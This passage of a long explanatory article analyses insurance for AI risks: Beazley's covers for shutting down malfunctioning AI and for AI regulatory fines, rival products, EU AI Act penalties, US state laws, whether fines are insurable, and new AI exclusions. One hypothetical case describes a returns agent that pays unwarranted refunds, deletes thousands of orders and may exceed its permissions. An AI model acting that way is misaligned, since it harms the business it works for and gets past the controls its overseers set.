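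The retailer may also be able to claim some costs. Beazley counts overtime and substitute services as "extra expense" if they reduce the loss of income, so temporary staff who set prices by hand should qualify. Repairing the AI probably would not. The kendo association's policy pays to investigate the cause of an interruption but excludes the cost of identifying or fixing errors in software. Investigating a faulty model largely means identifying its errors, so an engineer's invoice could be disputed. The policy also excludes "loss of market", so it is unlikely to cover income lost because customers read about the fault and moved to a competitor for good.

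The limit could be much lower for an AI system that runs machinery. The kendo association's policy has a £50,000 sub-limit for all losses connected with industrial control systems. If a manufacturer's policy had the same endorsement, the sub-limit might override a higher limit for AI shutdowns.

### Is it an industry first?

Beazley called the cover "industry-first", Insurance Journal reported. Cover for deliberate shutdowns isn't new, at Beazley or elsewhere. Corvus, another cyber insurer, covers the "reasonable and necessary intentional shutdown" of a computer system, in a list that begins with breaches and extortion. In March 2025 CFC announced cover for firms that shut systems down in response to a "cyber event", either to prevent greater losses or because a regulator makes them.

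CFC's version may cover some AI failures. The same announcement removed a £1 million sub-limit on non-malicious interruptions and added cover for staff mistakes such as a botched system upgrade. If an engineer installs a bad update to a pricing model and the shop has to close, CFC's client has a reasonable claim. The claim is weaker if the model malfunctions without anyone making a mistake.

Coalition is the most serious challenger to Beazley's claim. On an undated help page about its Systems Failure Amendment Endorsement, Coalition says the policy has "always" included systems failure cover, "including for voluntary shutdown to mitigate a loss". This covers a deliberate shutdown even if there was no attack. A Coalition client that switched off a faulty AI system could argue that the fault was a systems failure and that the shutdown reduced the loss. Coalition might answer that a system that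 is still running hasn't failed.

Corvus, CFC and Coalition don't name AI in these descriptions of shutdown cover. Coalition's 2024 endorsement did name AI, but as a cause of security failures and payment fraud. Other early AI products covered different losses. InsurTech Insights' *AXA XL Introduces New Cyber Coverage for Gen AI Risks* lists breaches of the EU's AI Act among the losses that AXA XL covers. CIR Magazine's *Armilla and Chaucer partner on groundbreaking AI cover* describes a liability policy for customers' claims when a model underperforms. Beazley's claim to be first therefore holds up if it means the first cover written expressly for switching off a firm's own AI, but it is doubtful if it means that no firm could previously have claimed for such a shutdown.

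The express wording still has some value. If Beazley defines a malfunction sensibly, its clients shouldn't need to argue about systems failure, whereas a Coalition client would have to make that argument, though it might win.

### Similar covers and legal rules

**System failure cover** pays when computers stop by accident. The usual causes are software bugs, failed updates and human error, according to *The System Is Down* by the law firm Lowenstein. Insurers define the term differently. Corvus' *Cyber Coverage Explained* warns that some limit "system failure" to administrative errors, such as misconfiguring an update. Even broad definitions tend to require that something stopped working unintentionally. AI Voluntary Shutdown is for systems that haven't stopped working but shouldn't be left on.

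Chubb tells brokers to ask whether a client has dependent business interruption cover in case an AI vendor fails. Clients often have some, but not much. The kendo association's policy pays up to £500,000 when the association's own systems fail but only £100,000 when a supplier's do. The supplier must provide something necessary under a written contract, so an employee who relies on a free chatbot account probably has no claim when the chatbot goes offline.

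The policy can pay less for a long outage than for a short one. If Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google or IBM has a cloud failure of more than 72 hours, the £100,000 limit falls to £50,000, because an outage of that length could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Beazley's *Catastrophic Cyber Risks* considers an outage that lasts only 70 hours. Under its policy wording, the kendo association could still claim up to £100,000 after 70 hours but no more than £50,000 after 74. Many AI companies rent their computing power from these four firms, so a failure at one of them could trigger the lower limit even if the association's contract is with another company.

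The shutdown cover may also exclude rented AI systems. Insurance Journal described it as protection for firms that suspend their "own" AI systems. For lost income, the kendo association's policy counts only computers that the policyholder operates and either owns or leases, and the software on them. Many firms' chatbots run on a provider's servers. If Beazley reused the old definition, a firm that switched off a faulty rented chatbot might not be covered, because the chatbot isn't its own system and the supplier has had no outage. Beazley may well have changed the definition, since the product would otherwise be little use to many of its clients, but a broker should check.

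**Product recall insurance** is for manufacturers that have to take goods back from customers. It typically pays for notices, transport, disposal and replacements, but only if the product could injure someone or damage property. The retailer doesn't sell its pricing system. A software company that withdraws a faulty AI product is more like a manufacturer, but it has nothing to collect or destroy. Its main losses are refunds, missed sales and customers' claims, and shutdown cover would probably pay only for the missed sales.

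Policyholders who spend money to avert an insured loss can sometimes recover it from their insurers. Marine insurance has had "sue and labour" clauses for centuries, which let a shipowner recover the cost of, say, hiring a tug to save an insured ship. English courts haven't extended this right to insurance in general. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal refused to make Yorkshire Water's liability insurers pay for flood works that the company had built to prevent further claims. German law, by contrast, generally requires insurers to reimburse reasonable spending to avert or reduce an insured loss.

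These rules would rarely cover an AI shutdown. They mostly concern money the policyholder has spent, whereas a firm that switches off its AI mainly loses income. They also apply only if the policy would have covered the loss the firm averted. Without an endorsement, a cyber policy may not cover the loss from selling televisions for a pound, in which case the insurer owes nothing for stopping the sales. Cover written expressly for shutdowns avoids both problems.

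### Five hard cases

**A slow decline in accuracy.** Suppose a bank's fraud detection model catches 95% of frauds in January and 80% in September, when the bank finally turns it off and suspends new accounts for a week. The malfunction has no obvious start date. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) asked David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, when the clock starts on a claim over a model that degrades slowly. The date matters because Beazley's business interruption cover applies to failures that the firm "first discovers" during the policy period. If the bank's dashboard showed the decline in February and the policy began in March, the insurer could argue that the bank discovered the failure before the policy began.

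The bank would do better with a threshold agreed in advance, such as a detection rate below 85% for two weeks running. This would define a malfunction and fix the date it began. Even so, the cover would probably pay only for the week without new accounts. The bank would still bear the losses from frauds the model missed between January and September, unless another policy covered them.

A retailer might switch off its chatbot because the supplier has warned that the latest version may reveal one shopper's orders to another, even though the retailer has seen no such case. Beazley's announcement seems to encourage this kind of caution, since it refers to acting before significant harm. But it also refers to "malfunctioning" AI. If engineers later find the flaw in the retailer's version, the retailer can argue that the chatbot was already malfunctioning but hadn't yet caused harm. If they find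 that its version was never affected, the retailer has shut down a working system, and the cover may not apply.

The older wording suggests that a shutdown over a false alarm may not be covered. The kendo association's policy provides breach response services for an "actual or reasonably suspected" breach, but its shutdown endorsement requires an actual failure of security. Adding "reasonably suspected" to the AI endorsement would largely settle false-alarm claims in the client's favour.

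A retailer's chatbot may stop working because its supplier withdraws the underlying model, either after finding a safety problem or to retire an old version. Voluntary shutdown cover doesn't naturally apply, because the retailer didn't choose the shutdown. Dependent business interruption cover is a poor fit too, since the kendo association's policy requires an "unintentional and unplanned" interruption of the supplier's systems, and the supplier acted on purpose. The retailer could argue that the interruption was unplanned from its own point of view, but that argument would probably fail because the definition is about the supplier's computers.

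In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. An Italian business that relied on it would have had a long interruption without an attack or technical fault. Of the five cases, this is the one Beazley's cover is least likely to help with, and a second supplier may be better protection than any endorsement.

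A regulator might order a lender to suspend its AI credit scoring during an investigation into possible bias. The older shutdown endorsement covers official orders only when they result from hacking or malicious code. CFC also ties its cover for regulatory shutdowns to a cyber event. A UK town council's 2025–26 policy from Coalition (2026) lists governmental orders among its standard exclusions, although a buyer may be able to add an exception.

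The lender would therefore need the AI endorsement to keep the older endorsement's provision on official orders but drop its link to hacking. The word "voluntary" in the cover's name doesn't rule this out, because the older endorsement has the same name and still covers official orders. If Beazley dropped the provision, timing could decide the claim, because a lender that suspended the system the day before the order arrived would have a much better case than one that waited for it. Beazley's separate cover for AI investigations wouldn't obviously help, since it is described as covering defence costs and fines, not lost income.

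In a hypothetical case, a retailer's AI agent for returns pays £200,000 in refunds to customers who sent nothing back, and deletes 4,000 orders, before anyone notices. The retailer switches it off and closes its returns department for three days. An insurer might object that the shutdown did not come "before" significant harm. That would be a harsh reading, because the agent would have caused further losses if left on. The older clause also covers shutdowns that "limit" a loss, which implies that some of the loss has already happened.

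The shutdown cover should therefore pay for income lost in the three days, above the waiting period and retention. It probably won't pay for the refunds, because the kendo association's policy excludes the loss of the policyholder's money outside its crime cover. Whether it pays to recover the deleted orders depends on which policy the retailer has. The UK wording pays to recover data only after a security breach, while Beazley extended this to system failures in its 2025 US policy. Under the US policy, the retailer would have to show that the agent's deletion of the orders counted as a system failure.

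The retailer might do better to argue that the agent caused a security breach. Beazley's UK definition of unauthorised use includes the use of computers "in an unauthorised manner" and doesn't require an outsider to be involved. An agent that exceeded its permissions and got past the retailer's controls could arguably meet that definition. The retailer could then claim for both the data and the shutdown under the older terms, without the AI endorsement. The argument would fail if the retailer had given the agent permission to issue refunds and delete orders, and the agent merely used those powers badly.

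## Cover for AI investigations and fines

An investigation can be expensive for a firm even if it never leads to a fine. Suppose a data protection authority asks the online retailer how its pricing system uses customers' browsing histories. The retailer needs a lawyer to draft the reply and an engineer to reconstruct what the system did. If the authority then finds a breach, it may also fine the retailer.

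Beazley's AI Regulatory Defence and Penalties cover is for both legal costs and fines. Insurers can usually pay for a client's lawyers, but many countries don't let them pay the client's fines.

### Defence costs and penalties

Beazley seems to have adapted the cover from the Regulatory Defense and Penalties section of its older US Breach Response policy. That section pays legal costs and civil fines when a regulator takes action over a data or security breach. The AI version probably keeps the same structure but applies when the action is over misuse of AI instead of a breach.

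In the older section, a regulator's request for information is enough to start the cover. A buyer should check that the AI version starts as early, because much of the work comes at the beginning. Under the Council of the EU's (2026) text, the EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises some AI systems directly, may demand information, inspect a firm's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It may also order the firm to explain its AI systems and preserve its data. It can use many of these powers before it opens a formal investigation, so a policy that covered only the formal investigation would leave the firm to pay for the earlier stage itself.

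Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that defence costs may rise with AI, partly because an AI system's actions are harder to explain. When a clerk refuses a loan, the bank can show a regulator the rule the clerk followed, but if the bank used a machine-learning model to make the decision, it may have to pay a statistician to test thousands of past decisions.

An investigation can leave a firm with costs beyond its defence and any fine. The Council's text allows the AI Office to reclaim the full cost of its enforcement work from a firm that broke the rules, and a policy would need to name that cost for cover to be certain. An investigation can also end in binding commitments instead of a fine. A firm might promise to have an outside expert test its model every quarter, and over several years the tests could cost more than a modest fine. An insurer would probably class them as ordinary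 compliance spending, which Beazley's older section excludes.

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how much can fall outside both parts of the cover. In 2023 the commission accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The settlement contained no fine, but it banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years and required the company to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. A policy like Beazley's might have paid Rite Aid's legal costs, but probably wouldn't have covered the loss of the system.

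### What "unintentional misuse" may include

One example of unintentional misuse is an employee pasting patients' details into a public chatbot to get a summary. The employee pasted the details on purpose, but the firm didn't mean to break the law. In *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, Sellers reports that the broker Daniel Winn described such leaks as insurers' core concern about clients' own use of AI.

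Even here, the policy has to specify whose intention counts. If the employee knew that the firm forbade the use, an insurer could argue that the misuse was deliberate. Many liability policies avoid this problem by counting only what senior managers knew or intended, and a buyer should ask for the same term.

A firm can also break the law by mistake while using an AI system exactly as it intended. Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in Dublin might buy American software that scores its staff's moods, and never check whether European law allows it. A policy that excluded only deliberate breaches of the law would cover this case, while one that excluded intentional use of the system might not.

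A firm can break the law through an AI model without anyone choosing to. For example, a recruitment model trained on the firm's past hiring might rank women lower. The firm's insurance claim is strong if it discovers the bias when the regulator does. The claim is weaker if a tester reported the bias in March and the firm kept using the model until the regulator wrote in September. The firm was arguably careless in March, and by September the insurer could argue that the firm had accepted the risk.

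Liability policies often deal with such disputes by paying defence costs until a final ruling establishes deliberate wrongdoing. Some then require the policyholder to repay the money. This wording is valuable to a firm with a plausible defence because many regulatory cases settle without such a ruling. Without this wording, an insurer could refuse to pay the lawyers at the outset because the regulator alleges that the firm acted knowingly.

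A careless breach of the EU AI Act can still lead to a fine. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach among the factors that authorities consider when they set the fine, along with how far the firm cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. A finding of negligence rather than intent may therefore both reduce the fine and help preserve the cover.

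The firm's own disclosures can also affect a claim. Some insurers require policyholders to disclose their AI use and governance as a condition of cover, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. If a regulator found that staff were using an AI tool the firm had never listed, the insurer might use the same finding to refuse the claim. One of the brokers Sellers quoted said insurers lack a consistent set of questions about AI and largely leave brokers to volunteer what seems relevant, which makes such omissions harder to avoid.

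"AI washing", or exaggerating a product's use of AI, probably falls outside the cover, because a firm that advertises AI it doesn't have is misleading investors or customers rather than misusing AI. Beazley has written about the first US penalties for it, a combined $400,000 from two investment advisers. Beazley discusses it as a risk for directors and officers, so a policy for them is the more natural place to look for cover.

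### Why ordinary cyber policies may not pay

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) pointed out that many cyber policies limit their regulatory cover to "privacy events" and similar categories. It warned that new rules on AI transparency, deepfakes and automated decisions can also lead to investigations and penalties.

Suppose hackers steal job applications from a recruitment agency. A data protection authority investigates, and the agency's cyber policy pays for its lawyers. A year later, an equality regulator investigates the same agency because its AI gives older applicants lower scores. This investigation doesn't involve a data breach, so a policy that requires one won't pay, although the second investigation may well cost more than the first.

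Privacy investigations can also go uninsured. The retailer's use of browsing histories might break the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, without a security breach. Some cyber policies cover the wrongful collection or use of personal data as well as its loss, but others may not.

Beazley's new cover could fill this gap fully or only in part. The recruitment agency can claim for an investigation under equality law if the policy covers misuse of AI under any law, but not if it covers only breaches of laws written specifically for AI. The phrase "regulatory non-compliance" in Business Quarter's report suggests the broader version. The difference matters because regulators have mostly pursued AI cases under older privacy and consumer laws.

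### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most important law written specifically for AI, and it can apply to firms outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. INNOQ's *Article 99*, a guide to the Act's penalties, lists three levels of maximum fine. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

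The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and extended some of this leniency to "small mid-caps", firms that are too large to count as small businesses but have fewer than 750 staff. They get the lower maximum fine for most breaches, but not for banned practices.

| Breach | Maximum for a large firm | Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover | Small firm with €20 million turnover |
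|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Breaking most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €3 million | €600,000 |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €1 million | €200,000 |

For the mid-cap, the maximum fine for a banned practice is almost 12 times the maximum for breaking most other duties. The middle level of fines covers the duties of "deployers", meaning firms that use AI systems, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. A company can therefore be fined at this level even if it doesn't build AI.

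The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on firms under its direct supervision to make them submit to an inspection or comply with an order. These penalties can be up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €13,700 a day for a firm with annual turnover of €100 million. Beazley's cover is unlikely to help a firm that refuses, because the firm would struggle to argue that its conduct was unintentional.

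The Act has come into force in stages. The dates in this table come from the European Union's amending regulation and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and duties on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and most rules on penalties |
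| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

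The transparency duties are already a realistic source of accidental breaches. For example, a marketing agency might publish a convincing AI-generated video of a celebrity and forget to label it. But a firm that uses an AI system breaks the new bans only if its purpose is to produce the forbidden material. According to the recitals of the European Union's regulation, accidental generation by a user isn't a breach. A provider, however, can break the bans unintentionally if its system foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

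The high-risk duties matter to many more businesses, but they are a year or more away, partly because the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, the European Parliament reported. The law presumes that firms following an official standard comply with the duties it covers, so the lack of standards leaves careful firms less certain that they comply.

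A lender that buys a one-year policy in December 2026 will get little protection against fines for breaking the high-risk duties, because the policy will expire at about the time those duties begin. A regulator could still act against the lender's credit scoring under privacy, equality or consumer law, which is another reason to want cover that isn't limited to AI laws.

Some accidental breaches could come later, from older systems. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If the lender redesigns its scoring model in 2028 without realising that this ends the exemption, it will break the law by mistake.

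### US laws

Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is poorly suited to cover against unintentional misuse because its main bans for private firms depend on intent. For example, a firm may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory result doesn't prove intent by itself. The cover would exclude a firm that intended to discriminate, but a firm without that intent shouldn't be fined under this ban anyway. In Texas, the cover is therefore mostly useful for paying lawyers to show that the firm had no such intent.

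The state's attorney general enforces the law and must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a firm could have fixed but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it couldn't fix. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, suits the cover better because a careless firm could break it without meaning to. It required firms to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The governor signed it with reservations, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. They have reopened the law more than once, so a buyer should check its current text and start date when renewing a policy.

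The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so firms have to keep complying unless Congress or a court overrides it. If a court struck down a law during an investigation, a firm would have legal bills but no fine, so it would need the part of the cover that pays defence costs.

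### Can a firm insure a fine?

The usual argument against insuring fines is that it defeats their purpose. The EU AI Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". If a retailer faces a €2 million fine and its insurer pays everything above a €50,000 retention, the retailer directly pays only 2.5% of the fine. The insurer and its other customers bear most of the rest, though they did nothing wrong. On this view, a court that enforced the policy would help the retailer escape the law.

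This argument is strong when a firm has weighed the likely fine against the likely profit and decided to break the law, but weaker for the Dublin call centre, which didn't know its software was illegal. The prospect of a fine can't deter a firm from breaking the law unknowingly, but it can encourage the firm to check whether it is complying. The argument's strength in such cases therefore depends largely on whether the firm could reasonably have discovered the breach and how much insurance weakens its incentive to look.

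Supporters of insurance also point out that fines can hurt innocent people. A large fine might bankrupt a small company, cost its staff their jobs and leave nothing for customers with claims against it. But paying a fine doesn't compensate those customers. Fines collected by the AI Office, for instance, go into the EU's general budget. The EU also requires member states to consider smaller firms' economic viability when imposing penalties, which should prevent some of the hardship. Concern for victims is therefore a better argument for insuring compensation than for insuring fines. The case for insuring a fine is strongest when a small firm took reasonable care and still broke a complicated rule.

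**England** has no general statute on whether fines can be insured. In 2010 the Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed. An insurer could cite that case, though it wasn't about insurance, to argue that a company must bear its own punishment. In an older case, a motorist fined for driving without insurance recovered the fine from his brokers. They hadn't made it clear to him that his insurer had collapsed, and he didn't know he was uninsured.

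Since 2016 the UK Supreme Court has taken a more flexible approach to claims that involve illegal conduct. It considers whether rejecting the claim would serve the purpose of the law the claimant broke, and whether that would be proportionate. A firm now has a reasonable argument for cover if its breach was wholly innocent and almost none if it was deliberate, but negligent breaches are harder to decide. *The Policyholder Review 2024/25* (2025), by the policyholder law firm Stewarts, lists GDPR fines among the unresolved issues in cyber insurance, and AI fines raise much the same problem.

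The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bars the firms it regulates from buying insurance against its fines or paying claims for them. It allows them to insure the cost of defending themselves. If a bank's chatbot misled mortgage customers, the bank could claim for its legal costs but not for an FCA fine, even if the error was innocent.

**Italy** is stricter. Its insurance code bans and voids contracts that transfer the risk of administrative fines, even for innocent breaches. An Italian firm should therefore value Beazley's policy only for the defence costs it covers, and ask for a lower price if the insurer has also charged for covering fines.

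In Germany, where Beazley's AI covers may now be on sale, no general statute forbids insuring administrative fines, and lawyers disagree about whether public policy does. In 2018 the law firm DLA Piper and the broker Aon reviewed 30 European countries and found that firms could generally insure GDPR fines in only two, Finland and Norway, and could not in 20. The law in the other eight was unclear. Courts may well treat AI Act fines the same way, since these are also administrative fines with maximums linked to turnover.

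**US states** differ too. A California statute bars insurers from paying fines when the attorney general or a local prosecutor sues under the state's main consumer protection laws. It also bars them from paying for the defence, although firms can generally insure their legal costs. Delaware's courts are much more willing to enforce insurance contracts and have allowed companies to insure punitive damages.

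New York doesn't allow insurance for punitive damages, but its highest court looks at what a payment is for. In 2021 the court ruled that a $140 million payment by the investment bank Bear Stearns to a US regulator wasn't a penalty under the bank's insurance, because the amount was based on its clients' profits. A firm that settles an AI investigation may have a better claim if the agreement states how much of the money compensates the people it harmed.

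Insurers often respond to these differences by agreeing to pay fines only "where insurable by law". This wording protects the insurer from promising something illegal, but leaves the policyholder unsure whether a fine is covered. Two retailers in different countries could pay the same premium for the same policy, and only the one in Finland might be able to recover its fine.

A clause is better for the buyer if it applies the law of whichever relevant place most favours cover. Beazley's US Breach Response policy has such a clause. It could help a company based in Delaware whose fine comes from a state with unclear rules. An Italian court probably still wouldn't enforce a contract that Italian law makes void, and the clause can't override the FCA's ban.

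### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a €5 million cyber policy with no retention and a 10% sub-limit for AI investigations and fines, which gives it €500,000 of cover for them. It spends €400,000 defending itself and is then fined €2 million, so its total cost is €2.4 million.

| How the policy treats the costs | Payment if the fine is insurable | Payment if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Defence costs count towards the sub-limit | €500,000 | €400,000 |
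| The sub-limit applies only to the fine | €900,000 | €400,000 |
| There is no sub-limit | €2.4 million | €400,000 |

If the defence costs count towards the sub-limit, only €100,000 is left for the fine. The firm must pay the other €1.9 million itself, even in a country that allows insurance for fines. A buyer who sees "€5 million" and "regulatory penalties" on the same page could easily expect the policy to cover the whole €2.4 million.

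If the fine is uninsurable, all three versions pay €400,000. The sub-limit still matters if a long investigation increases the firm's legal costs. If those costs reach €700,000 and count towards the sub-limit, the insurer pays only €500,000 and the firm pays the remaining €200,000 as well as the fine.

The 10% is invented, and real limits vary widely. Winn told Sellers that some insurers cover AI up to the full policy limit, while one or two cap it at around £250,000. A cap of that size wouldn't even cover the defence costs in this example.

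### Earlier covers from AXA XL and QBE

AXA XL introduced cover for breaches of the EU AI Act in 2024, as part of an endorsement for generative AI risks. The insurer's chief underwriting officer for cyber presented it as a product for companies developing their own generative AI, so a firm that only uses a rented chatbot may not qualify. AXA XL offered the endorsement with its CyberRiskConnect policy in North America, the UK, Europe and Asia, according to Life Insurance International.

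Exactly what the endorsement pays for is unclear. InsurTech Insights described it as covering "liability", which could include fines or only claims from people harmed by the breach. By that description, the endorsement also applies to only one law, so a company under investigation in Texas or under the GDPR would need other cover.

QBE North America's cover came closer to what Beazley now offers. Coverager's *QBE North America introduces AI-focused cyber insurance coverages* describes cover for "fines, penalties and defense costs" under evolving AI regulations, and mentions the EU AI Act and planned US state laws. QBE probably announced the cover in 2025, because it unveiled its QCyberProtect policy in 2024 and Coverager places the announcement a year later.

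| | AXA XL | QBE North America | Beazley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2024 | Probably 2025 | September 2026 |
| Laws | EU AI Act | Evolving AI regulations | Not specified |
| Fines | Unclear, described as "liability" | Yes | Yes |
| Defence costs | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Limited to unintentional conduct | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

QBE's cover may explain why Beazley didn't call its penalties cover an industry first. Beazley's would be an advance on QBE's if it covers penalties for misusing AI under any law. If it covers only penalties under AI-specific laws, the two are similar, and a buyer should compare their sub-limits and how they treat defence costs.

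## Exclusions, caps and separate AI policies

While Beazley was adding AI cover to its cyber policies, many US insurers were preparing to exclude AI from other kinds of insurance. Some cyber insurers had drafted caps on particular AI losses, and a few specialists were selling AI-only policies. A single firm might have a general liability policy that excludes AI and a cyber policy that caps cover for AI fines at a tenth of the limit, and its broker might then offer a separate policy to fill the gaps.

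### The standard US exclusions

Many US insurers build their liability policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. In January 2026 ISO issued three optional exclusions for generative AI.

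| Form | What it removes | Example of an excluded claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A chatbot recommends the wrong charger and a customer's laptop burns out |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advert defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | An AI-written manual leaves out a safety step and a customer gets hurt |

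The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system or model that learns from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It isn't clear how much other AI this definition includes. Lyons illustrates insurers' worries with a badly calibrated vision system that lets through a whole production run of faulty goods. But a system that only marks each item "pass" or "fail" doesn't obviously create content, so the standard exclusion might not apply to it. An insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, and that a price from the online retailer's pricing system is one too.

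The exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, and lawyers will argue about that phrase too. Suppose the retailer's copywriter asks a chatbot for a draft advert and rewrites half of it, and the final version contains a false statement about a competitor. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only a loose causal connection. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that one applies. The insurer has the better case if the chatbot invented the statement, and the retailer if the copywriter did. It may be impossible to tell which of them invented it if nobody kept the chatbot's draft.

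Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion forms, argues that exclusions help to keep insurance available, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk might turn the client away. He didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms when he spoke to Insurance Journal in July for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to firms that lose it to such exclusions. The broker Gallagher, which has less of a stake, says more vaguely in Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies.

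### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The US insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors' and officers' (D&O), errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability. It bars cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". In April 2026, Hopkins showed Lloyd's insurers the full text of an exclusion with those words in *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), without naming the insurer that wrote it. Independent Agent attributes the wording to Berkley.

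The text that Hopkins presented, which spans two slides, excludes claims over a chatbot's promises, a firm's failure to notice that someone else used AI, the firm's lack of an AI policy, its public statements about its AI plans, and breaches of any law that regulates AI.

The phrase "by any person or entity" means the exclusion could apply even if the company itself used no AI. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to forge an invoice, a finance director might approve it, and shareholders might then sue the directors over weak controls. The word "alleged" could also let an insurer refuse a claim because the lawsuit mentions AI, before anyone has established that AI was involved.

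Such an exclusion could leave a firm only partly covered after an AI investigation. Suppose a regulator fines a lender over biased credit scoring, and shareholders then sue the lender's directors. Beazley's penalties cover might pay for the lender's defence against the regulator, but a D&O policy with the absolute exclusion would pay nothing towards the shareholders' lawsuit.

Courts may not enforce an exclusion this wide. Bain & Company found that 95% of US companies use generative AI, so excluding any use of it by anyone could remove a large part of a policy's cover. Some US courts won't enforce an exclusion that makes the cover illusory, and policyholders' lawyers have already raised that argument. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the AI exclusions.

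### An approved exclusion may never reach a policy

In the admitted market, an insurer generally has to file an exclusion with state regulators before using it. On 23 April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, according to PYMNTS, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

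The 80% is a share of requests, not of insurers or policies. An insurance group can file the same exclusion through several subsidiaries in dozens of states. A buyer therefore can't use the figure to estimate how likely an exclusion is at the next renewal.

Some of these exclusions may never be used. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the ones it had filed. Ropes & Gray says insurers often file broader wording than they intend to use, to have it ready. Competition may also discourage insurers from using the exclusions. If two insurers quote the retailer similar prices and only one excludes AI, the retailer will probably choose the one that doesn't.

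The filing still puts the client at some risk, because the insurer can add the exclusion at a later renewal with little warning. The client may then have only a few weeks to find another policy.

The filings also miss part of the market, because insurers in the surplus market don't need the same approval. Independent Agent reported that some of them were already using AI exclusions. Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally believes insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in, though she has a financial interest in the subject because her new company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk. She is probably right about liability insurance, but cyber insurers have been adding AI cover, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually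 Pays?* points out. Beazley's first endorsement is an example.

### Possible exclusions for AI agents

Cyber insurers may still exclude some AI losses. In August 2026 Reuters reported that parts of the industry were discussing two targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. The other would apply when an AI agent makes a costly decision while "acting as designed", which some insurers might classify as a non-cyber event.

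The agent exclusion could conflict with a cover like Beazley's AI Voluntary Shutdown. If an agent sold televisions for a pound, the retailer would call that a malfunction, but an insurer with the exclusion could say the agent had worked as designed. A policy with both terms would need to specify which takes priority.

Beazley did not sound keen on exclusions at the time. Its spokesperson told the same reporters that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and said, "As new AI risk emerges, we are developing new coverage." Its covers for AI shutdowns and regulatory penalties followed four weeks later.

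### The sub-limits that QBE and Beazley drafted

In April 2026 the Financial Times, citing brokers and documents, reported that QBE and Beazley had drafted sub-limits, or caps on payouts, for different AI losses.

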